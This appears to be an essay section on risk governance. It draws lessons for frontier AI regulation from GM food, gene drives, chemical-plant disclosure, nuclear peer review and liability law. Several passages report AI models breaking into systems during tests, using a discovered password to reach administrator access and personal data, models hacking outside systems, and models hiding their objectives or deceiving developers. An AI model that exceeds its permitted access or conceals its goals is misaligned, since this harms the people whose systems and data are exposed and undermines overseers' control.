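Others blamed the press for European resistance to GM food. Spiked's *GM food* (2002), an opinion piece, revisits the case of Árpád Pusztai, a scientist who had said on television in August 1998 that GM potatoes harmed rats. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, reviewed his research the next year and found it "flawed in many aspects of design, execution and analysis". The critics were probably right about health, since a 2016 review by the American national academies found no sign that GM foods on the market were less safe to eat than conventional ones. But Pusztai can't have started the European resistance, because approvals had stopped four months before he spoke.

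Marris and colleagues tested the ignorance explanation in a project known as PABE, which held 55 focus group sessions in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain between September 1998 and October 1999. Participants did know little about genetic engineering, but most of their worries didn't depend on mistakes about it. They asked why anyone needed GM food, who had decided to develop it, who would gain, and who would answer for unforeseen harm. They drew on what they knew of companies' and regulators' past behavior, above all the handling of BSE ("mad cow disease"), which they saw as typical of such institutions. They didn't demand zero risk, but they distrusted officials who denied being uncertain.

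Focus groups can't show how common a view is, and people may give a researcher reasons that sound more respectable than their real ones. The best support for PABE's account is that participants made such similar arguments in every country, although the press had covered the subject far more heavily in some than in others. Their arguments also changed little over a year in which the British and French controversies became much fiercer, which is evidence against the view that people got their ideas from newspapers.

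In *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception*, Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2004) used data from a 1999 survey in 17 European countries. They sorted 4,524 respondents by whether they thought GM food would benefit many people and whether they thought it posed risks to future generations.

| View of GM food | Share of respondents | Share of that group who would encourage it |
|---|---|---|
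| Benefits and risks | 18% | 52% |
| Benefits, no risks | 14% | 81% |
| Risks, no benefits | 62% | 17% |
| Neither | 6% | 27% |

About half the people who saw risks in GM food were willing to encourage it if they also saw benefits. Even people who worried little about the risks were unenthusiastic if they saw no benefits. The gap in support between the most and least worried was about 0.7 points among people who strongly believed in the benefits, and only 0.3 among those who saw none. Gaskell and colleagues concluded that reassuring the public about risk was largely irrelevant, since most people had seen no reason to take any risk. They compared GM food with mobile phones, whose sales rose every year despite headlines about possible health effects, because people found phones useful.

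The percentages leave out everyone who was neutral or didn't know, so opinion was less settled than the table makes it look. It is also hard to tell which belief came first, since somebody who dislikes GM food for other reasons may deny that it has benefits. The American figures add to this doubt. The soya was the same and American shoppers gained little more from it, yet 69% of Americans called GM food useful, compared with 46% of Europeans. Perhaps Americans trusted the companies and regulators more. Gaskell and colleagues found that both trust and knowledge mattered. Each correct answer in a ten-question biology quiz lowered the odds of seeing only risks, rather than both risks and benefits, by about a tenth.

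The rival explanations are largely compatible. Someone who believes one of the quiz's false statements, that ordinary tomatoes contain no genes, may still be right that the seed company gets the profit. Fernbach and colleagues' result concerns the most extreme opponents, whereas most of PABE's participants were ambivalent. Better biology lessons would have corrected some fears about health, but would not have given anyone a reason to accept uncertainty for the seed company's benefit. People were also more favourable to medical uses of the same science, and Marris and colleagues attribute this partly to better testing and information, as well as to the benefit to patients.

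### The argument over "GM Nation?"

In 2003 the British government paid for a public debate called "GM Nation?" on whether farmers should grow GM crops commercially. Estimates of the number of local meetings range from 400 to 700, according to the Open University. Anybody could attend or send in a form, and GMWatch, a campaign site opposed to GM crops, reports the results of 36,557 forms. Of the respondents, 54% never wanted to see GM crops grown in Britain, 2% would accept them in any circumstances, and 8% were happy to eat GM food.

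Supporters of GM crops objected that campaigners had filled the meetings. The organisers had foreseen this and also ran ten discussion groups, each meeting twice, for people with no real involvement in the controversy. According to FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?* (2003), the board in charge of the debate concluded that the general population preferred caution, with more trials and with benefits "to society (not just for producers)". An independent team of evaluators then commissioned a survey of 1,363 people chosen to match the population. The main result was that 36% opposed GM food, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004).

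The forms therefore exaggerated the opposition, though the two figures measure different things. People who didn't oppose GM food didn't necessarily support it. In the same survey, according to Ipsos' *GM Food*, 85% thought too little was known about its long-term effects on health, while 45% agreed that GM crops could benefit consumers. PABE had found the same ambivalence. An open invitation measured how strongly the keenest people felt, so a government that wanted to know what everyone thought needed the survey sample. Rowe et al. (2005), drawing on their evaluation of the debate, point out that it is hard to establish whether exercises of this kind do any good.

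Participants suspected that the government had already decided, and that the debate was "only a camouflage". In March 2004 ministers approved one GM maize for growing, with conditions. Its maker, Bayer, withdrew it within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. The debate had not given the public a veto, but the maize had few willing buyers and so could not absorb many extra costs.

### What a shopper's refusal can do

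European consumers had more influence as customers than as citizens. A few supermarket chains bought food for millions of people and could switch to non-GM soya at modest cost, so a fairly small threat to their sales was enough to change what manufacturers bought. PABE's participants understood this and wanted labels partly so that they could boycott GM products and "send a message" about matters other than health. Labels also give shoppers who read them a choice, which turns eating GM food from a danger into a risk for them.

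Shoppers could refuse GM products only where labels identified them. The EU does not require labels on meat, milk or eggs from animals that ate GM feed, and Europe has continued to import large amounts of GM soya for its livestock. A shopper's refusal also did not help an organic farmer worried about pollen from a GM crop in the next field.

One reason AI is harder to refuse than GM food is that so many people gain from it. Shoppers could boycott GM soya without losing anything they would miss, but giving up a chatbot that helps with homework or computer code is a real sacrifice. In this respect AI is closer to the mobile phone. Some users will share the labs' view that the benefits are worth the risks. But if Gaskell and colleagues' finding carries over to AI, the people who see benefits are also those whose support depends most on how large they think the risks are. Evidence of danger could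 then change opinion on AI more than it did on GM food, where most people saw no benefit and so didn't go on to weigh the risks.

Refusing to use AI also doesn't end a person's exposure to it, since scammers and insurers can use it on people who have never opened a chatbot. Large customers could copy the supermarkets more easily than individuals can. A bank or a health service could refuse to buy from any lab that doesn't meet its safety conditions, and losing several such customers would hurt the lab. But the supermarkets could switch to a non-GM supplier, while a bank that drops one lab will probably go to another. That may punish a careless company, but it leaves the public exposed to frontier AI in general.

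### Mosquitoes that leave the village

People can be exposed to engineered mosquitoes without buying anything. The British company Oxitec has modified a species that carries dengue so that female offspring die young. Males don't bite, and the inserted gene fades from the population once releases stop. In November 2016, residents of the Florida Keys held a non-binding vote on a trial. About 58% of voters across the county were in favour, but about 65% were against in Key Haven, the neighbourhood chosen for the trial. This was the reverse of Wellenberg, where the village voted yes and the canton voted no. People elsewhere in the county may have been more willing because they would share the benefit of fewer mosquitoes without being the first to live with the experiment. The mosquito control authority dropped Key Haven and made its first releases elsewhere in the Keys in 2021.

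A gene drive is meant to last in a population. Normally a parent passes each of its gene copies to half its offspring. A gene drive cuts the matching chromosome and copies itself into the gap, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. If the drive works perfectly, does its carriers no harm, and the insects mate at random, a wild share *w* of gene copies in one generation becomes *w*² in the next, because an offspring keeps wild copies only if both parents supply one. A drive that starts at 1% of gene copies reaches about 27% after five generations and 92% after eight, which may take less than a year in mosquitoes. An ordinary gene with no advantage would still be at around 1%.

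Target Malaria, a research consortium funded largely by the Gates Foundation, hopes to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that carry malaria in Africa. It planned to introduce them in stages. In 2019 it released several thousand sterile males at Bana, a village in Burkina Faso, and on 11 August 2025 it released a second strain, whose offspring are mostly male, at another village. Neither strain carried a gene drive. Project staff asked for individual consent from people in whose homes they collected mosquitoes. For the releases, they sought the agreement of each village as a whole, so no single resident could veto them. The national biosafety agency also approved the releases.

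Critics, including the campaign organisation ETC Group, disputed whether villagers had understood enough for their agreement to count. On 22 August 2025, eleven days after the second release, Burkina Faso's military government ended all the project's work in the country and announced that its mosquitoes would be destroyed. Opponents of the project welcomed this as a defence of national sovereignty. But malaria kills about 16,000 people a year in Burkina Faso, mostly young children. Their families had no more say in the halt than the project's opponents had had in the release. The villages' agreement had been enough to start the trial, but the villages had no power to stop the government from ending it.

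Even a perfect consent procedure in one village would not be enough for a gene drive, because mosquitoes cross borders. Burkina Faso has six neighbours, and its consent would in effect commit them all. Publishing an AI model's weights also commits people who had no say in the decision, but everyone who then uses the model makes a further decision, whereas a gene drive spreads without one.

AI labs could copy Target Malaria's order of work more easily than its consent procedure. The project began with insects that would die out by themselves, so a government that changed its mind could still stop it. A lab that offers a model through its own computers for a year before publishing the weights gives regulators a similar chance, provided that someone outside the lab has the authority to block publication before the year ends.

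## Disclosure and self-regulation: evidence from the chemical industry

Unlike Harvard's neighbours in Cambridge, who could question its plans before the laboratory opened, people living beside chemical plants have often learned what was in the tanks only after it escaped. After accidents in Italy and India, governments made chemical companies disclose more, and the companies promised to regulate themselves. Economists have since measured how well each approach worked. American policy on frontier AI now relies on much the same combination of disclosure and self-regulation.

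### Seveso and Bhopal

On 10 July 1976, a reactor at the ICMESA chemical plant north of Milan overheated and released a cloud of vapour over Seveso and neighbouring towns. The plant belonged to Givaudan, a Swiss subsidiary of the drug maker Hoffmann-La Roche. The overheating had produced dioxin, one of the most toxic compounds known. Managers told local officials the next day that chemicals had escaped, and Givaudan's laboratory in Switzerland identified the dioxin within days. But the Italian authorities did not learn of the dioxin until about ten days after the accident, when animals were dying and children had skin sores. They began evacuating the worst-hit area two weeks after the accident and moved more than 700 people. Nobody died immediately, but about 200 people developed chloracne, a disfiguring skin disease.

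On the night of 2 December 1984, about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a chemical used to make pesticides, leaked from a plant beside crowded settlements in Bhopal, in central India. Indian officials eventually accepted more than 5,000 death claims, and campaigners put the toll several times higher. More than half a million people were injured. Many residents ran, which made them breathe in more of the gas. A wet cloth over the face would have given some protection, but nobody had told them that. The doctors who treated them did not at first know what the gas was.

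The plant belonged to Union Carbide India, and the Union Carbide Corporation in Connecticut owned 50.9% of that company. The parent had supplied the basic design, and in 1982 it sent a team that listed serious safety problems. Indian managers ran the plant, and by December 1984 they had switched off the refrigeration that kept the chemical cool. The flare meant to burn escaping gas was also out of service. The Indian authorities had licensed the plant and let people settle next to it. The parent blamed sabotage by a worker and said its subsidiary was responsible for operations. An observer could trace the loss to decisions in Connecticut, Bhopal or New Delhi, but for the people in the settlements it was a danger whichever decisions were to blame.

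Rajkumar Keswani, a local journalist, had been warning in print since 1982 that the plant could destroy the city. His articles changed nothing, because his readers had no power over the plant and the people in charge ignored him.

The Indian government gave itself the sole right to sue on the victims' behalf and claimed more than $3 billion. In February 1989 it settled for $470 million without asking them. That is about $820 for each of the roughly 570,000 people whose claims succeeded. Most of the injured first received 25,000 rupees, less than $1,000, and then a similar sum after a court ruling in 2004. Union Carbide's share price rose on news of the settlement.

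### The right to know

The European Community adopted the first Seveso directive in 1982. Operators of plants holding large quantities of dangerous substances had to send the authorities a safety report and prepare for emergencies. Governments had to make sure that people whom an accident might harm knew what to do, and an amendment after Bhopal specified that residents should get this information without having to ask. A second directive in 1996 opened the safety reports to the public and let residents give their opinion on plans for new plants. A third, in force since 2015, requires basic information about each site to be permanently available online.

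Union Carbide made methyl isocyanate, the chemical that leaked at Bhopal, in the United States too, at its plant in Institute, West Virginia. In August 1985 that plant leaked a different toxic chemical, and about 135 people went to hospital. Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act the next year. The act required companies to tell local emergency planners what they stored and to report accidental releases immediately.

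The act also created the Toxics Release Inventory. Factories with at least ten employees that handled more than a set amount of any of about 300 listed chemicals had to report each year how much they released into the air, water and ground. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then had to put the figures in a database that anyone could search. The inventory set no limit on releases, so a company could double its emissions of a listed chemical without breaking this law, as long as it reported them.

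### Share prices and emissions

The EPA first released the full figures on 19 June 1989. In *Pollution as News* (1995), the economist James Hamilton measured how investors reacted with an event study, a method that estimates how far a share's return on a given day departs from what the market's movement would predict:

abnormal return = *R* − (α + β*R*ₘ)

Here *R* is the share's return that day and *R*ₘ is the market's. The numbers α and β come from the share's earlier behaviour and describe how it usually moves with the market. Hamilton found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in value on the day the data came out, beyond what the market explained. The loss was well under 1% of a typical company's value in his sample, but it means that investors had learned something new. He also found that the more pollution a company reported, the more likely journalists were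 to write about it.

Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found in *Information as Regulation* (1997) that the 40 companies whose share prices had fallen most later cut their emissions more than other companies in their industries. Some companies acted before the figures came out. In 1988 Monsanto promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90% by the end of 1992, and it later reported that it had.

The law was meant to inform residents, but there is less evidence that they could use the information. Linda Bui and Christopher Mayer studied house prices in Massachusetts and found no significant response to the inventory. Residents may already have known which factories smelled, or may never have looked at the data. Selling shares is also much easier than moving house. Disclosure did help residents, but largely because it embarrassed managers and worried investors.

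Reported releases of the chemicals that stayed on the list throughout fell by almost half between 1988 and 1999. The inventory wasn't the only cause, because Congress tightened the law on air pollution in 1990 and the EPA ran a separate programme of voluntary cuts. Part of the reported decline also didn't reflect lower pollution, because a factory that drops below the reporting threshold disappears from the data even though it still pollutes. Lori Bennear (2008) estimated in *What Do We Really Know?* that this could explain up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts.

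The figures also come from the companies, which may estimate their releases instead of measuring them. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the reports with readings from EPA air monitors and found that large reported cuts did not always show up in the air. They also tested the reports against Benford's law, a pattern common in measurements that range over several sizes. The chance that such a number begins with the digit *d* is

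*P*(*d*) = log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

Under Benford's law, about 30% of the numbers should start with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. The factories' reports for lead and nitric acid did not fit this pattern, although the monitor readings did. Rounding and crude estimates can also distort first digits, so the mismatch doesn't prove fraud. But both chemicals are heavily regulated, and companies have the most to gain from reporting low numbers for such chemicals.

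### Responsible Care

The industry responded to Bhopal with Responsible Care, a programme that began in Canada and that the main American trade association adopted in 1988. Every member had to accept a set of principles and follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution and talking to neighbours. The association wanted to repair the industry's reputation, which Bhopal had damaged even for companies that had never handled methyl isocyanate.

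The Toxics Release Inventory made it possible to test the programme, since both members and non-members had to report. Andrew King and Michael Lenox did so in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using emissions from 1987 to 1996 weighted by toxicity. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox attributed this to careless members benefiting from the programme's good name without paying for cleaner equipment. In those years members assessed their own progress, and the association did not publicly expel anyone for falling short.

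Members and non-members differed in other ways, which could have affected the result. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) tried to allow for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* and still found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. But when the same economists studied accidents, they found that membership made them about two-thirds less likely. Companies seem to have followed the codes better where doing so protected them too. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment and may kill its staff, whereas most of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbours.

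The association made outside certification compulsory in the 2000s, so these results describe the programme mostly at its weakest.

### Peer review after Three Mile Island

American nuclear power companies also adopted self-regulation after an accident. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and its operators misread what was happening. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but the lesson had not reached the operators at Three Mile Island. By the end of 1979 the industry had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a nuclear power station joined.

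INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years, including engineers from rival plants, and grades it from 1 to 5. The grades are confidential, but each year INPO has presented them to a meeting of the industry's chief executives. The industry's mutual insurer also considers them when setting premiums. Joseph Rees took the title of his book on the system, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), from a belief common among the operators that another serious accident anywhere would put them all out of business.

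Unplanned automatic shutdowns are one sign of how well a nuclear plant runs. American reactors averaged about seven each in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. INPO can't take all the credit for that either, since the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had also tightened its rules. Peer review also missed some problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through nearly the whole thickness of the reactor's steel lid, which neither INPO nor the NRC had caught.

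Outside inspection, and what could happen to a company that ignored it, probably explain more of nuclear self-regulation's greater success than fear for a shared reputation does. Chemical companies had the same fear after Bhopal, so it can't explain why their self-regulation did worse. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. Its criticism carried much more weight after the NRC shut the plant in 1987, having learned that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the chief executive soon left.

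Nuclear operators also risked less by helping one another. Most were regional monopolies that sold electricity at regulated prices, so a company that shared what it knew about valves didn't lose customers to a neighbouring one.

### Three state laws for frontier AI

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the nearest American equivalent of a right-to-know law for frontier AI. It applies mainly to labs with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Labs must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects staff who report such dangers, and fines can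 reach $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports the same revenue threshold, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, that also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

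A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a covered lab's annual revenue. The right-to-know law's fines weren't what worried Monsanto either, so a disclosure law with small fines can still work if publicity puts enough pressure on companies. But the Toxics Release Inventory gave a number for each factory, so journalists could rank them. Labs are harder to compare because each writes its framework in its own words, with its own definitions of danger. Under SB 53, the state can punish a lab for breaking its framework, but the lab may also weaken the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, it publicly explained why. Such a rule would have required that explanation but would not have prevented the change.

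Incident reports under SB 53 are also exempt from California's public records law. The emergency services office will publish only an anonymised summary each year, and SB 53 does not require a lab to tell the people whose systems its model entered. The definition of an incident is narrow too. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer counts if the deception points to a greater risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach, which OpenAI took at least 29 days to report to the agency, would probably not have qualified.

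There are security reasons for some of this secrecy. In 1990 Congress told the EPA to make chemical plants describe their worst possible accident, including how many people it could reach. Officials later worried that terrorists would use these descriptions to choose targets, and in 1999 Congress restricted their publication. Since then people have had to read them in a government reading room, where they can take notes but not make copies. AI labs likewise shouldn't publish instructions for defeating a model's safeguards. Security is a reason to leave out technical details, but it hardly justifies hiding which company had an accident.

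The Illinois audits address the weakness that de Marchi and Hamilton found in the chemical data, because someone other than the company will check what it reports. How well the audits work will depend largely on who chooses and pays the auditor, and on how much of the audit the public can read.

### Anthropic's warning to investors

The fullest disclosure by a lab so far was made under a law meant to protect people buying shares. Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the American securities regulator in June 2026. The draft leaked in September, and the company published the document on 26 October. Nolan (2026) counts about 94 pages of warnings in the filing of roughly 300 pages in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that its ability to measure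 whether its models are aligned "may decline" as the models get better at hiding their objectives.

Some of the warnings describe past events, including the break-ins by Anthropic's models during cybersecurity tests. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports from the filing that one model used a password it had discovered to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and read an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. It also conceded that competition for the best model could push capabilities ahead of safety measures.

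Investors bought the shares anyway. CBS News reports in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* that the company raised a record $81.3 billion and that its shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, against an offer price of $83. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that they closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price.

The warning may still have affected the price. Hamilton could compare each company's shares with their past behaviour, but Anthropic's shares had no trading history. Investors also knew about the warning before the company set the offer price, so the $83 already reflected what they thought of it. Most of them had heard it before, since Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

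A more basic reason not to expect much from share prices is that shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares. If an AI accident did $2 trillion of damage, other people would bear whatever the company couldn't pay, and investors would have no financial reason to care about that part. Human extinction is the extreme case, because an investor who sold early to avoid it would be no better off than one who held on. The threat of a lower share price can give a lab reason to avoid harms that would lose it customers or get it sued, as it did for polluters, but share prices don't reflect most of the catastrophe that Anthropic described.

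The prospectus also serves a different purpose from the Toxics Release Inventory. Investors have a harder time suing a company over a risk it warned them about, which encourages companies to list many risks. According to Mills's article, the prospectus has almost 70,000 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Investors who read them and buy the shares are taking a risk in Luhmann's sense, in return for a chance of profit. Everyone else can read the same warnings but has no such choice about whether to accept the risks.

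### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a one-page agreement with President Trump, formally titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which he called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the companies promise to set up internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to give the staff who run those controls enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems. They also promise outside assessments and to have an independent committee of each company's board review reports on the controls.

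Trump described the Accord as "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", and the text leaves room for future laws. On the same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, the Accord's internal controls depend on managers listening to the kind of staff whose warnings OpenAI's executives had recently dismissed.

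Both critics and supporters of the Accord see gaps in it. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope of their own oversight. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the framework "in many ways a positive step" but thinks it leaves questions unanswered. The best argument for the Accord is that there is no federal law to replace it. Duball reports that Trump opposes one and that Congress is at an impasse, while the Speaker of the House says that changes in the technology have made an earlier House AI task force's proposals obsolete. A voluntary promise of outside assessment is better than none, as long as politicians don't treat it as a reason to stop working on a law.

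### The labs' planned Standards Authority

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also planning a permanent body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed the work in mid-September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. It would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody has yet explained what the body could do to a lab that ignored its standards.

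The labs modeled their plan on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves, but without federal oversight the plan is closer to Responsible Care. Most brokers who deal with the public must belong to FINRA by law. FINRA can fine them or ban them from the business, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves its rules and can overturn its decisions. The labs originally wanted federal oversight too, and dropped it only after a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration.

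| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | The Accord | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks a company | Mostly the company itself | INPO staff and engineers from other operators | Its own staff, a board committee and outside assessors | Auditors whom the authority certifies |
| What a careless company faces | Little in practice | A bad grade before its peers and higher insurance costs | No announced penalty | Not yet explained |
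| Government backing | Environmental regulators, separate from the programme | A regulator that can close the plant | The White House signed it, but no agency enforces it | None planned |

Supporters of self-regulation can reasonably argue that a government body might be worse. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, favors independent standards and audits over a regulator controlled by the White House, because such a regulator could reward friendly companies and punish others. The labs also currently understand their models better than any agency does. In the opinion piece *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj applies to AI the nuclear industry's image of companies as hostages of one another. He recommends that AI companies follow that industry's example, but he also considers government regulation essential.

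Frontier AI labs resemble nuclear power operators in some respects. There are only a few of them, so they can watch one another closely, and one lab's disaster could lead to strict laws for them all. But they compete for the same customers, and a Google engineer who inspected OpenAI's next model would learn information that would be very valuable to Google. Using professional auditors could partly solve that problem. A joint decision to slow down might also break American antitrust law unless the government authorised it. No Chinese lab signed the Accord, whereas INPO covered every nuclear power station in the United States.

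The main thing missing is a regulator that can stop a careless lab. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that voluntary rules will need binding enforcement or federal oversight behind them. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, similarly concludes from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies have a narrow role but can't substitute for public oversight. The evidence from Responsible Care and Peach Bottom supports both. The Standards Authority could still be useful, because if a later law made its standards compulsory, the testing methods and trained auditors would already exist. A new agency would need years to develop them.

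Confidentiality would still be a problem for people outside the labs. Nuclear operators are frank with INPO partly because it doesn't publish its grades, but this means families near a reactor can't find out how its peers rate it. They have to rely on the NRC's published inspection reports. If the Standards Authority also kept its findings secret, outsiders would have no public regulator's reports to read instead.

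Insurance would also be hard to copy. INPO's grades matter to chief executives partly because a bad grade raises their companies' insurance premiums, and the insurer that sets those premiums would have to help pay for an accident. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers could still charge a careless lab more to cover ordinary break-ins, but they would have to cap their payouts for a catastrophe, and any loss above the cap would not affect the premium.

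## Who pays when the harm happens

Liability insurance pays out only when the customer owes somebody money, so it can restrain a lab only as far as the law makes the lab liable for harm. Tort law, which covers most claims between strangers, imposes that liability after the harm has happened. Victims can claim damages without having agreed to the risk beforehand, whereas Wolfenschiessen would have received its yearly payments only if it accepted the repository.

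A lab that has to pay for a stranger's loss is risking its own money too, which gives it a reason to take more care. The stranger still faces what Luhmann calls a danger. Liability gives the lab this reason only if the victim can find out who caused the harm, prove it in court and collect the money.

### Negligence, strict liability and the judgment-proof problem

Under negligence, the usual rule, a defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the test as an inequality. A defendant is negligent if it left out a precaution for which

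*B* < *P* × *L*

Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the loss without it and *L* is the size of the loss. If a $1 million test would have eliminated a 1% chance of a $1 billion loss, the lab should have run it, because the expected loss was $10 million.

Under negligence law, people harmed by a frontier model would struggle to identify a reasonable precaution that the lab failed to take. Nobody yet knows how to make such a model behave reliably, and most of the evidence about what the lab did is on the lab's own computers. A lab that took every reasonable precaution would owe nothing, even if its model did enormous harm.

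Strict liability makes the defendant pay for harm however careful it was. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of being hit by rubble from somebody's blasting and losing a hand to a neighbour's pet tiger. American courts apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and remain dangerous even when done carefully. Weil wants it to cover frontier AI. Although hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, the activity in question is building the most capable models, which is uncommon because only a few companies do it. Strict liability also covers harm that precautions can't prevent, so it gives a lab a reason to consider whether to release the model at all.

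Under either rule, victims can collect only what the defendant has. Shareholders have limited liability, so they don't owe the company's debts. Some statutes also cap what the company itself must pay for an accident. Even without a cap, once a possible harm exceeds the company's total worth, making that harm ten times larger adds nothing to what the company could lose. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

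### A profitable release that leaves society worse off

Suppose, using invented numbers, that releasing a model now would earn a lab $10 billion and benefit others by $20 billion, but carry a 0.1% chance of causing $50 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $50 billion, so society's expected net loss is $20 billion. But if the lab can pay at most $500 billion, its expected liability is only $0.5 billion. It therefore expects to gain $9.5 billion from the release, even under strict liability and if courts never make mistakes.

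The lab also has too little reason to spend on safety. Halving the chance of disaster would be worth $25 billion to society but only $0.25 billion to the lab, so the lab would turn down a $1 billion safety programme that could halve that chance.

Compulsory insurance would increase the money available to victims. Suppose the law required the lab to buy enough cover to bring the total to $1 trillion, and the insurer charged exactly what it expected to pay out. The lab's expected cost would rise to $1 billion, and it would still gain $9 billion. Release would stop being profitable only if the total exceeded $10 trillion. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurance companies, together have less than $1 trillion of capital. Nobody could sell enough cover to reach $10 trillion, so a law requiring it would in effect ban the release.

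Insurance could still help in ways the premium doesn't reflect. An insurer with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake would want to inspect the model, and it could refuse cover until the lab fixed any problems the insurer found. The insurer would then share in the decision to release the model, but the people exposed to the risk would have no more say over the insurer than over the lab.

Weil has a different remedy for harms too large for anyone to pay. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he proposes punitive damages, which are damages beyond the victim's own loss, for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of catastrophe. A lab would pay for the disaster it might have caused while it was still solvent and the courts were still open. If a near miss has a probability *q*, the extra damages needed to make up for the shortfall are

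*D* = *p*(*H* − *A*) / *q*

where *p* is the chance of catastrophe, *H* the harm it would do and *A* the most the lab can pay. Suppose the model in the example has a 10% chance of a near miss, after which the lab would withdraw it. The damages would then be 0.1% of $49.5 trillion, divided by 10%, or $495 billion. The lab could just about pay that. But if the chance of a near miss were only 1%, the damages would have to be $4.95 trillion, and the lab would again run out of money. The table ignores the near miss's own, much smaller damage.

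| Rule (all figures invented) | Lab's expected payments | Lab's expected gain from releasing |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $10 billion |
| Strict liability | $0.5 billion | $9.5 billion |
| Strict liability, with insurance raising the total to $1 trillion | $1 billion | $9 billion |
| Strict liability and near-miss damages, 1% chance of a near miss | $5.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Strict liability and near-miss damages, 10% chance of a near miss | $50 billion | −$40 billion |

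In the last case the lab would lose $40 billion and society only $20 billion, because the lab pays for all of the harm but receives none of the $20 billion benefit to others. This is a good argument against making labs pay in full. If the chance of catastrophe were 0.03%, the expected harm would be $15 billion and society would gain a net $15 billion from the release, but a lab that had to pay for all of the harm would lose $5 billion, so it would hold the model back. A government could correct this by paying the lab for some of the public benefit, though it would have to measure that benefit first.

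### Would near-miss damages work?

A court applying Weil's rule would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened, and hundreds of billions of dollars would depend on the estimate. The two sides could find experts whose estimates differed by a factor of a hundred. American law is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the victim's compensation would rarely be constitutional. If the near miss had done $1 billion of damage, the award in the example would be 495 times the compensation. Weil recognises in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that current law greatly limits such damages, and he wants to expand them, but a statute can't simply override a constitutional limit.

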